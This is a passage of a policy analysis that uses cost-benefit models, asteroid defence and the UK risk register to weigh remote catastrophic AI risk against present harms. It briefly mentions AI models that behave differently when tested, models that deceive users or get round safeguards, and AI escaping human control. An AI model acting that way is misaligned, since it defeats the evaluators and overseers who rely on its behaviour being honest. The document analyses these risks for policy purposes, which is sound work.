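A simple case shows when waiting is the better choice. A catastrophe would cost £10,000 billion, and a government has to choose one of three options:

- **Act now:** spend £1 billion and remove 10 per cent of the risk.
- **Wait for a warning:** spend an expected £0.3 billion and remove 4 per cent of the risk. The cost is lower because the government may never need the full programme, but some warnings will come too late.
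- **Do nothing.**

If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the net benefits in billions of pounds are:

acting now = 10,000 × 0.10 × *p* − 1 = 1,000*p* − 1

waiting = 10,000 × 0.04 × *p* − 0.3 = 400*p* − 0.3

| Chance of catastrophe | Net benefit of acting now (£ billion) | Net benefit of waiting (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.12% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 1.7 |
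| 1% | 9 | 3.7 |

Waiting is worth its cost only if the probability is above 0.075 per cent, so below that the government should do nothing. Acting now is better than waiting if 600*p* is greater than 0.7, which means a probability above about 0.12 per cent. Between these two thresholds, the government should wait. An ordinary cost-benefit test compares acting now only with doing nothing, so it would approve immediate action at any probability above 0.1 per cent. Between 0.1 and 0.12 per cent, it would approve the programme too soon.

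At 1 per cent, the government loses £5.3 billion in expected value by waiting. Waiting is best only within a narrow range.

These results depend on how good the warning is. Suppose monitoring costs £0.1 billion and there is a 20 per cent chance of an alarm, after which the government spends £1 billion on a programme. That gives the expected cost of £0.3 billion. With a catastrophe this unlikely, nearly all the alarms are false. Suppose also half of all catastrophes would give a warning in time, and the later programme would then remove 8 per cent of the risk. That gives the overall reduction of 4 per cent. The next table varies only the share of catastrophes that give a timely warning.

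| Catastrophes that give a timely warning | Risk removed by waiting | Probabilities at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | about 0.04% to 0.35% |
| 80% | 6.4% | about 0.05% to 0.19% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.075% to about 0.12% |
| 25% | 2% | none |

If fewer than 37.5 per cent of catastrophes give a timely warning, waiting is never the best option. In that case, the government should act now if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent and otherwise do nothing. This matters for AI because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

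False alarms also matter because each costs £1 billion. If the chance of one fell from 20 to 5 per cent, waiting would be best for probabilities of catastrophe from about 0.04 to 0.14 per cent. If the chance of a false alarm rose above 30 per cent, waiting would never be best.

The government could also prepare while it waits. Suppose that spending another £0.1 billion on designs, legal powers and trained staff would let it respond faster, raising the share of warnings that come in time from 50 to 80 per cent. This option would remove 6.4 per cent of the risk for £0.4 billion. It would be the best choice between about 0.06 and 0.17 per cent. A government that can't decide between acting and waiting should therefore look for cheap ways to shorten the lead time.

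### Early dates and distant dates

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when nobody knows when a danger will arrive, early dates deserve more attention in planning than their probability alone would suggest. Many other people will have had time to work on the danger if it comes late, but only the people working now can help if it comes early.

His model compares AI of roughly human level arriving within 20 years ("soon") with its arrival 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He assumes that nobody knows how hard it will be to make such AI safe. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra year of work is worth ten times as much in the smaller effort. The relative value of work on the two problems is:

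value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (*p*ₛ ÷ *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ ÷ *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ ÷ *r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the chance of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. *s* and *l* stand for soon and later. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, with medians of 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, AI was four to five times less likely to come soon than later, but extra work on the possibility of it coming soon was about three times as valuable.

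The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work people do later. In a second model, today's work attracts more people, and the effort grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was three times as much for the later problem. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

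The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest figures in the first model gives about 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. A government therefore cannot use the model to decide how to divide its budget, but the model does show that a low probability of early arrival is not enough reason to ignore it. The estimates date from 2015, and forecasts of advanced AI have since moved earlier.

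Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect early dates partly because they hate to look silly. If someone prepares for a danger that has a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, 99 times out of 100 it won't, and the preparations will look like a waste. Officials who expect auditors to judge them by the outcome have the same reason to hold back.

A different problem with work aimed at distant dates is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord compared this to being nearsighted in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that the industry would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

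He saw four reasons to do some work early all the same:

- **Changing course:** correcting a mistaken plan helps more the sooner it happens.
- **Building skills and influence:** people who train early have longer to use what they learn.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Work that must happen in sequence:** a builder can't start the tenth floor before the ninth, and some research is similar, so adding more people at the end does not help much.

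If a danger is decades away, it makes sense to begin with general preparation, such as training specialists, building institutions and finding out which risks are real, and to leave most of the specific work until the threat is easier to see. Ord made an exception for early technical research that attracts other scientists to the subject or shows whether a risk is credible.

By 2026 Ord's median date for AI that could transform the world was 2038, but his 80 per cent range ran from three to a hundred years away. He pointed out that slow projects keep most of their value under such a wide range. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he saw a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive within that time, which lowers the book's expected value by only 20 per cent. The same calculation applies to a treaty or a new regulator, although a project that takes 20 years would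 lose far more.

Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while specialists who already worry about AI may focus too much on that possibility. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he recommended that governments hedge against early AI and also build institutions and treaties that may take many years. A government has enough staff to do both.

### Preparing for asteroids in stages

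Asteroid defence is a good example of acting on a remote risk in stages. The first stage is to survey the sky. A 2010 workshop report from the Secure World Foundation, which promotes cooperation in space, recommended doing this early because it would cost relatively little and let astronomers calculate orbits precisely. Astronomers could then rule out most apparent threats before anyone spent money planning to deflect them. They are still looking for many of the asteroids less than a kilometre across. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by 2020, a deadline that NASA missed by a wide margin. Its Near-Earth Object Surveyor, a space telescope designed for this search, is due to launch in 2027.

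The second stage is to agree in advance what evidence should lead to which action. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) collects observations, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together national space agencies. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) lists the thresholds.

| Action | Chance of impact | Time until impact | Size of asteroid |
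|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | above 1% | any | over 10 metres |
| Start planning space missions | above 1% | within 50 years | over 50 metres |
| Start planning on the ground | above 10% | within 20 years | over 20 metres |

The 1 per cent threshold for warnings is a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and telling them too late. Space missions take longer to prepare than evacuations, so planning for them starts at a lower probability and up to 50 years ahead. A government could apply the same principle to other risks, and require less evidence to begin measures that take longer.

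Deciding when to start is easier for asteroids than for AI. Astronomers usually know the exact date of a possible impact before they know how likely it is, as the US National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) explains. They can count back from that date to find the latest safe time to start. The council also warned that notification is no less urgent when the date is distant, because governments have to decide early to benefit from a long warning.

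The third stage is to test a defence before anyone needs it. On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, according to *Four years ago, NASA punched an asteroid* (2026). *Zkouška planetární obrany zanechala v asteroidu kráter jako stadion*, from the Czech broadcaster ČT24, reports that this was considerably more than models had predicted.

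To understand why, scientists needed a second mission. The European Space Agency built its Hera spacecraft in four years for €363 million. SpacePolicyOnline's *Against the Odds, Hera Lifts Off on Its Planetary Defense Mission* (2024) describes that as comparatively quick for a planetary spacecraft. Hera launched in October 2024, and the agency released its first close-up images on 25 November 2026. They show a crater the size of a stadium, a chaotic spin and hundreds of boulders orbiting the pair of asteroids. So it took more than four years to get a close look at the results of one test, which would be far too slow in an emergency.

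Asteroid 2024 YR4 triggered these arrangements. A telescope in Chile first observed it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that the network issued its warning on 29 January 2025, after the chance of impact passed 1 per cent. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all* (2026) reports that the estimate rose to 2.3, 2.6 and then 3.1 per cent before falling sharply.

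| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2025 | above 1% | – |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | – |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| May 2025 | ruled out | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | ruled out | ruled out |

The estimated probability of an asteroid impact normally rises before it falls. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1,000,000 kilometres long, and that the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it. If every point is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1.3 per cent. Better observations might shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If further observations exclude the Earth from the line, the chance drops to zero. At 3.1 per cent, about 31 out of 32 such scares should end this way. A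 rising estimate is therefore a reason to keep observing, but it does not mean the next estimate will probably be higher.

The Moon remained a possible target, and debris from an impact there might have damaged satellites. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) examined how space agencies could respond. In the worst case for a spacecraft collision, the asteroid would have to move 2,628 kilometres to miss the Moon. In November 2028, this would require changing its speed by 0.22 centimetres per second. About 50 days before impact, it would require 310 centimetres per second, about 1,400 times as much. But a change of more than about 0.34 centimetres per second might break up an asteroid of the most likely mass. To deflect it without that risk, engineers would have to act by early March 2029.

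Interplanetary spacecraft usually take three to five years to build, and then they have to reach their target. Barbee and colleagues concluded that deflection was impractical, even though the possible impact was seven years away. The remaining option was to smash the asteroid into small pieces with either a spacecraft collision or a nuclear explosive. The last launch date for the spacecraft collision was April 2032, so engineers would have had to start building between April 2027 and April 2029.

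Ground-based telescopes could not see the asteroid again until about June 2028. If agencies waited until then to learn whether it would hit the Moon, they might not have time to build a spacecraft that took five years, but would still have time for one that took three. Barbee and colleagues suggested starting work under conditional plans with "off-ramps", points at which agencies could stop or put the spacecraft to another use. For instance, agencies could send a reconnaissance mission even if the asteroid was going to miss the Moon, because NASA's scientific advisers already wanted a rapid flyby of an asteroid of about this size.

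Agencies did not have to decide, because two observations with an existing telescope ruled out a lunar impact two years early, before anyone had to pay for a spacecraft. In February 2026, astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to find the asteroid when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. *Space Mission Options* had predicted that a successful sighting would probably change the odds without settling the matter. Instead, the observations reduced the uncertainty more than thirtyfold and showed that the asteroid would pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, according to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026).

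## Weighing the risk against harms and benefits that are already here

The Lords committee said that existential risk "must not distract" ministers from more immediate dangers, and many critics think it already does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Today's risks include biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and deepfake pornography.

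The critics might mean that the public worries less about present harms, that legislators spend less time on them, or that funders give less money to reduce them. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### Public attention

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes people less worried about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential dangers from AI. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT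 to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase was statistically uncertain. Even after reading about extinction, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

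One result supports the critics. In the May experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the *impact* of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The larger June experiment found no such effect.

These experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, but they measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every danger as serious without giving anything up. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the findings do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

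Warnings of extinction also seem to be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on just over 1,000 people and found that those about jobs and children moved people most and those about existential risk least. In a British trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026, extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

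### Political time and money

A parliament can pass only so many laws in a session, so long-term AI risks may compete with present harms for political time even if the public cares about both. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it objects to giving superintelligence outsized attention when existing models already need urgent governance.

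In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms against what politicians had done. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that critics had largely failed to support the claim, but accepted that some distraction was possible, for instance if new rules applied only once AI reached some future level of capability. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

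These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have proposed more bills on biased hiring software, or they might have taken less interest in AI altogether. Finding out would require comparing similar legislatures that had heard different amounts about existential risk.

The evidence on money has the same gap. In October 2025 ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, education, labour, security and the arts, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). Present concerns were clearly still being funded, but they might have received more if there had been less concern about existential risk. Money for one cause comes at the expense of another only if the funder would otherwise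 have given it to the other. A donor who cares only about extinction would probably not have given to a campaign against biased software, but a science ministry with a fixed budget for AI research does have to choose, as does a researcher deciding what to work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists talent, funding and attention among the resources that critics think a focus on existential risk diverts.

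### What the next pound achieves

Even if work on existential risk takes money from work on present harms, the money may still be well spent. That depends on how much good an extra pound would do in each area, which has little to do with the size of the problems. Spending on a huge problem that nobody knows how to reduce does less good than spending on a small one with a cheap solution.

Suppose a government can spend £10 million on any of three programmes, with invented effects:

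- **Fraud prevention** stops £30 million of losses from AI-assisted fraud.
- **Control research** removes one 10,000th of the risk that AI causes human extinction within ten years.
- **Model testing** stops £20 million of fraud and removes one 20,000th of the extinction risk.

At the British rate of £2 million per death avoided, the deaths of all 69 million UK residents would be a loss of £138 trillion. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, control research is worth £138 million (£138 trillion × 1% ÷ 10,000), or £13.80 for each pound spent. The table leaves out discounting and future generations.

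| Chance of extinction within ten years | Fraud prevention: benefit per £1 | Control research: benefit per £1 | Model testing: benefit per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £3.00 | £0.14 | £2.07 |
| 0.1% | £3.00 | £1.38 | £2.69 |
| 0.2% | £3.00 | £2.76 | £3.38 |
| 1% | £3.00 | £13.80 | £8.90 |

Fraud prevention is the best choice if the chance of extinction is below about 0.14 per cent, model testing is best if it is between about 0.14 and 0.29 per cent, and control research is best if it is higher.

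The effectiveness of a measure matters as much as the probability of extinction. If control research and model testing each removed only a tenth as much of the risk, their benefits at a 1 per cent chance of extinction would equal those in the 0.1 per cent row, and fraud prevention would come first. Two officials who agree on the probability may therefore still disagree about the budget because they expect the measures to remove different amounts of risk.

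The ranking also changes as the government spends more. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, and each further £10 million of control research achieves half as much as the £10 million before it. The benefit per pound falls from £13.80 to £6.90, then £3.45, then £1.73. The government should pay for fraud prevention before the fourth £10 million of control research, even though the expected loss from extinction, £1.38 trillion, is far larger than any plausible loss from fraud. Returns on a minister's time can also diminish, so a first meeting about a neglected danger may achieve more than a tenth about a familiar one, however remote the neglected danger is.

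### Measures that help with both

A government can avoid part of this choice by favouring measures that reduce both present and longer-term harms. Some critics of existential-risk talk also recommend this. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that dealing with present problems, such as military misuse of AI, can also counter longer-term dangers.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a great deal of safety work that already addresses current systems. One example is adversarial robustness, or making a model hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. This helps a bank that uses AI to detect fraud, and could also help keep a more powerful system under control. Another is interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. *Mind the Gap!* notes that AI ethics researchers pursue a similar aim under the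 name of transparency. Safety research on how people can supervise very complex systems also has much in common with ethics research on accountability.

Incident reporting could help with both current harms and catastrophic risks. If companies had to report whenever a model deceived a user or got round a safeguard, regulators could deal with the immediate harm, and they would begin to collect the warning signs that the Lords committee found missing. Similarly, better protective equipment and wastewater monitoring would help against ordinary outbreaks as well as an engineered pandemic.

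But a measure that reduces both present harms and existential risk isn't always the best use of money. In the table, model testing ranks first only within a narrow range of probabilities. The claim that a measure does both is also easy to misuse, because almost any project can claim some long-term benefit. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. Some accounts of existential risk imply that this would not reduce the risk at all.

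Some work on remote dangers is necessary even for a government that wants to spend money only on measures with present benefits. One argument holds that ordinary precautions are enough, because human failings such as carelessness and greed lie behind every route to disaster. Even if that is true, somebody has to study how a catastrophe might unfold to find out which failings matter most.

Other measures help mainly against the remote risk and cost a great deal now. The clearest example is halting the development of advanced AI. Suppose a ten-year halt would remove the whole risk of extinction but leave the UK's economy, worth about £3 trillion a year, 0.5 per cent smaller throughout. The halt would cost £150 billion. Removing a 0.1 per cent risk would be worth £138 billion to UK residents, slightly less than the cost. Removing a 1 per cent risk would be worth £1.38 trillion, more than nine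 times the cost. One country acting alone could not remove the risk, so this calculation overstates the benefit to UK residents, but it also leaves out the benefits to people abroad.

### Growth against extinction

The loss may be far greater than 0.5 per cent of GDP if AI would otherwise make people much richer or healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, published two years before his model of spending on AI risk, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for such gains.

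In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

1% × *v* < 10%

Society should therefore stop when *v* reaches 10. Jones estimates that *v* is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, since they have more to lose by dying and need extra money less.

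How fast *v* rises depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which also drove Growiec and Prettner's results. With a coefficient of 1, *v* rises so slowly that society should use AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer if they survived, but they would face a one in three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, society should stop when *v* reaches 5. Since *v* is already 6, society should never start, whichever coefficient is right.

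Jones's second model adds health. Society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and if it survives, growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In its last two columns, AI immediately gives everyone unlimited consumption instead of faster growth.

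| Coefficient of risk aversion | Fast growth | Fast growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because welfare approaches a ceiling as wealth grows. Longer life can justify a larger risk, because a lower death rate can directly offset the increase in a person's chance of dying from extinction.

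Caring more about the future can make this planner more or less cautious. Jones lowered the discount rate in the case with unlimited consumption and a coefficient of 2. Without the health gains, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With them, it rose from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because future generations would live longer too.

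A committee cannot compare these limits directly with its own estimate for the next ten years. Jones's figures are for the risk *if society adopts the AI*, whereas the committee's estimate also accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives. Suppose the committee puts the ten-year risk at 1 per cent and the chance of arrival at 20 per cent. If any catastrophe would follow arrival quickly, the risk if society adopts the AI is 5 per cent. That is slightly above the limit for fast growth with a coefficient of 2, although the committee could fairly call its 1 per cent estimate remote.

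The limits also rest on an assumption that favours AI, which is that everyone who survives gets the benefits. If there is only an even chance that AI speeds up growth at all, the limit of 1.9 per cent in the bottom row falls to about 1 per cent. The limits also depend heavily on how close people already are to the ceiling in a given model. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with the same coefficient of 2, the limit was only 0.001 per cent.

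Jones acknowledges that the model omits other considerations. It compares using AI with never using it, but society might do better to wait and invest in safety first. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people feel that extinction is worse.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the option of waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfied:

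(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Delaying the launch of superintelligence might make it safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress in safety research. Its calculations weight all future years of life equally.

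| Risk if launched now | Best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if the risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 5% | none | 6.8 months |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, roughly 2.5 per cent of them die each year. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. That is much less than the 2.5 per cent who would die while waiting, so on this view a low risk of extinction is a reason to hurry.

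Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he often favours a short pause just before launch over slower development beforehand. He also notes that a pause might backfire, for example by coming too early and making people unwilling to pause again, or by pushing the work into military programmes or less careful countries.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that living people care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue after their own deaths. One reader complained that Bostrom gave too little weight to the chance that medicine might extend life without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse a view this narrow all things considered,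 but thought it worth working out as part of a fuller one. The argument shows that delay can lead to deaths, but its very high limits on acceptable risk depend on a cure for ageing that superintelligence may never produce.

### Putting present victims first

Adding up costs and benefits also ignores who receives them. At a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the £10 million of control research lowers each UK resident's chance of dying by one in a million. That reduction is worth £2 a person, but across the population it avoids 69 expected deaths. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice suffers a large and certain harm. Many people think her claim on the government is stronger than anyone's claim to a tiny reduction in risk, and that officials should not override it by adding up millions of small claims.

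This argument is especially strong when the people setting priorities are not the ones suffering. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy groups in the global North for treating existential risk as the most important danger while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere.

Nearly all prevention works by slightly reducing many people's risk, so a government that always put identifiable victims first would treat the sick before it vaccinated anyone, and more people would die. Extinction would also kill everyone who has a strong claim today, including the pensioner. It would leave nobody to compensate, whereas the government can compensate a victim of fraud.

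Giving priority to the worst off can favour less caution about AI. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain from new medicine, so giving them extra weight would shorten the best delay before launch. That assumes the medicine would reach them.

A government can give present victims some priority by giving their losses extra weight. At a 1 per cent chance of extinction, if a pound lost to fraud counts the same as any other pound, control research is the best of the three programmes. Model testing is the best if a pound lost to fraud counts between about 3.5 and 7 times as much, and fraud prevention is the best if it counts more than that. Ministers who want to put present victims first should be able to say roughly what weight they would use.

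Some duties to present victims do not depend on how their harms weigh against the risk of catastrophe. If a government's own software wrongly stops disabled people's benefits, the government is causing the harm and has to put it right, even if the same money would prevent more expected deaths elsewhere.

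## Recording the risk in government and revising the judgement

UK officials keep a classified list of the most serious dangers facing the country, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publish a version for businesses, charities and local emergency planners. The newest edition of the published version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. The rules for compiling the register tend to keep out a remote chance of catastrophe from AI or rank it very low, even though the register seems the natural place to record such a risk.

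### How a register loses a remote risk

The UK's National Risk Register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials score each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026). For accidents and natural hazards, likelihood means the chance of the event within five years. For malicious risks such as cyber attacks, the period is two years, because these threats can change much faster.

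| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but both estimates would score 1. Looking only five years ahead also makes it easy to miss risks that grow. The hypothetical risk described earlier, which doubles every decade, has a 22.6 per cent chance of happening within 80 years. Officials who reassessed it every year over that five-year period would still give it the lowest score for the first 25 years.

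In the 2023 table that the Lords committee used, the top level of the impact scale covered any disaster that killed more than 1,000 people, so one that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everybody would both score 5. Suppose the first has a 10 per cent chance of happening within five years and the second a 0.05 per cent chance. The expected loss is 200 deaths from the first and 34,500 from the second, counting only UK residents. But the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1, so anyone who set priorities by the scores would rank the disaster with the smaller expected loss first.

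Officials also assess each risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill and put the chance of this at 5 to 25 per cent. A pathogen that killed most of humanity would be one of the extremes they exclude. The register can therefore include pandemics and a nuclear exchange between other countries without including an existential risk.

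Before they score a risk, officials have to decide whether it belongs in the assessment at all. Guidance for the older National Risk Assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), required a hazard to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Guidance for the National Security Risk Assessment, another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, generally required a 1 in 100,000 chance within the next year. These are almost exactly the same threshold, since five years at 1 in 100,000 adds up to 1 in 20,000. (The second document also gives it as 0.00001 per cent, which is 100 times too low.)

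An extinction risk of 0.1 per cent over ten years would qualify, because it is about 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the threshold. A risk of one in a million over ten years would not qualify, and neither would the impact of an asteroid more than a kilometre across.

A remote risk from AI is more likely to fail the other tests. For malicious threats, officials looked for credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability to attack, and for hazards, they wanted evidence of the probability. An AI system that escapes human control fits neither category well, because there may be no human attacker and there is no record of past cases. The same guidance let officials leave a risk out of the assessment either because they judged it too improbable or because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". They put the risks they left out on a list for future review.

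Many of these rules make sense because the register helps people prepare for emergencies, and they often need the same generators, stockpiles and trained staff whatever the cause. A county council can plan for a week without electricity but not for human extinction. Leaving extinction out of the register is reasonable as long as another part of government assesses the risk and works to prevent it.

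*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a December 2021 report by a House of Lords committee on risk planning, criticised the government for looking only two years ahead. This made it easy to neglect dangers that develop slowly or are unlikely in any one year. The government has since extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks and begun a separate assessment of long-term risks.

### AI as a chronic risk

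The UK Government published that separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term challenges, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and the effects of AI, that gradually wear down the country's economy, security or way of life. Officials gave these risks no probability scores, because they thought such methods worked less well for continuous problems that affect whole systems. Instead, they held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might worsen one another.

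This suits the gradual version of the threat, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, much better than it suits a sudden loss of control. A sudden loss of control would be a single event at a particular time, which is what the main register is for, but officials may lack the evidence to score it there. Whenever officials update the main register, they must show how chronic risks affect the emergencies on it, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier. This requirement covers AI's contribution to emergencies already on the register, but not emergencies missing from it.

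In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI Risk Register included loss of control, but he did not say whether the next register would (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide to the 2026 register still describes AI as a chronic risk. Its list of new entries includes failures of data centres and of the criminal justice system, but not loss of control of AI.

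The government records the risk, but Jarvis gave no probability, time period or level of confidence. Without those, nobody outside government can tell whether the department's view has changed or compare it with the Lords committee's.

### The American law

The US Congress addressed the problem of short horizons in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which sets a 30-year horizon. The Act also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to estimate likelihood and consequences separately, cover threats with a very low likelihood, and explain what makes the risks hard to assess. The Secretary must therefore report a lack of evidence about a danger rather than leave the danger out.

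RAND's 2024 assessment for the government covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It found that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. Assessing AI alongside other extreme dangers makes it easier to compare budgets.

The American law's weakness is that it requires a new report only every ten years. That interval is short enough for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The British analysis of chronic risks has a similar problem, because ministers promised a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could mean 2029.

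### Keeping a judgement up to date

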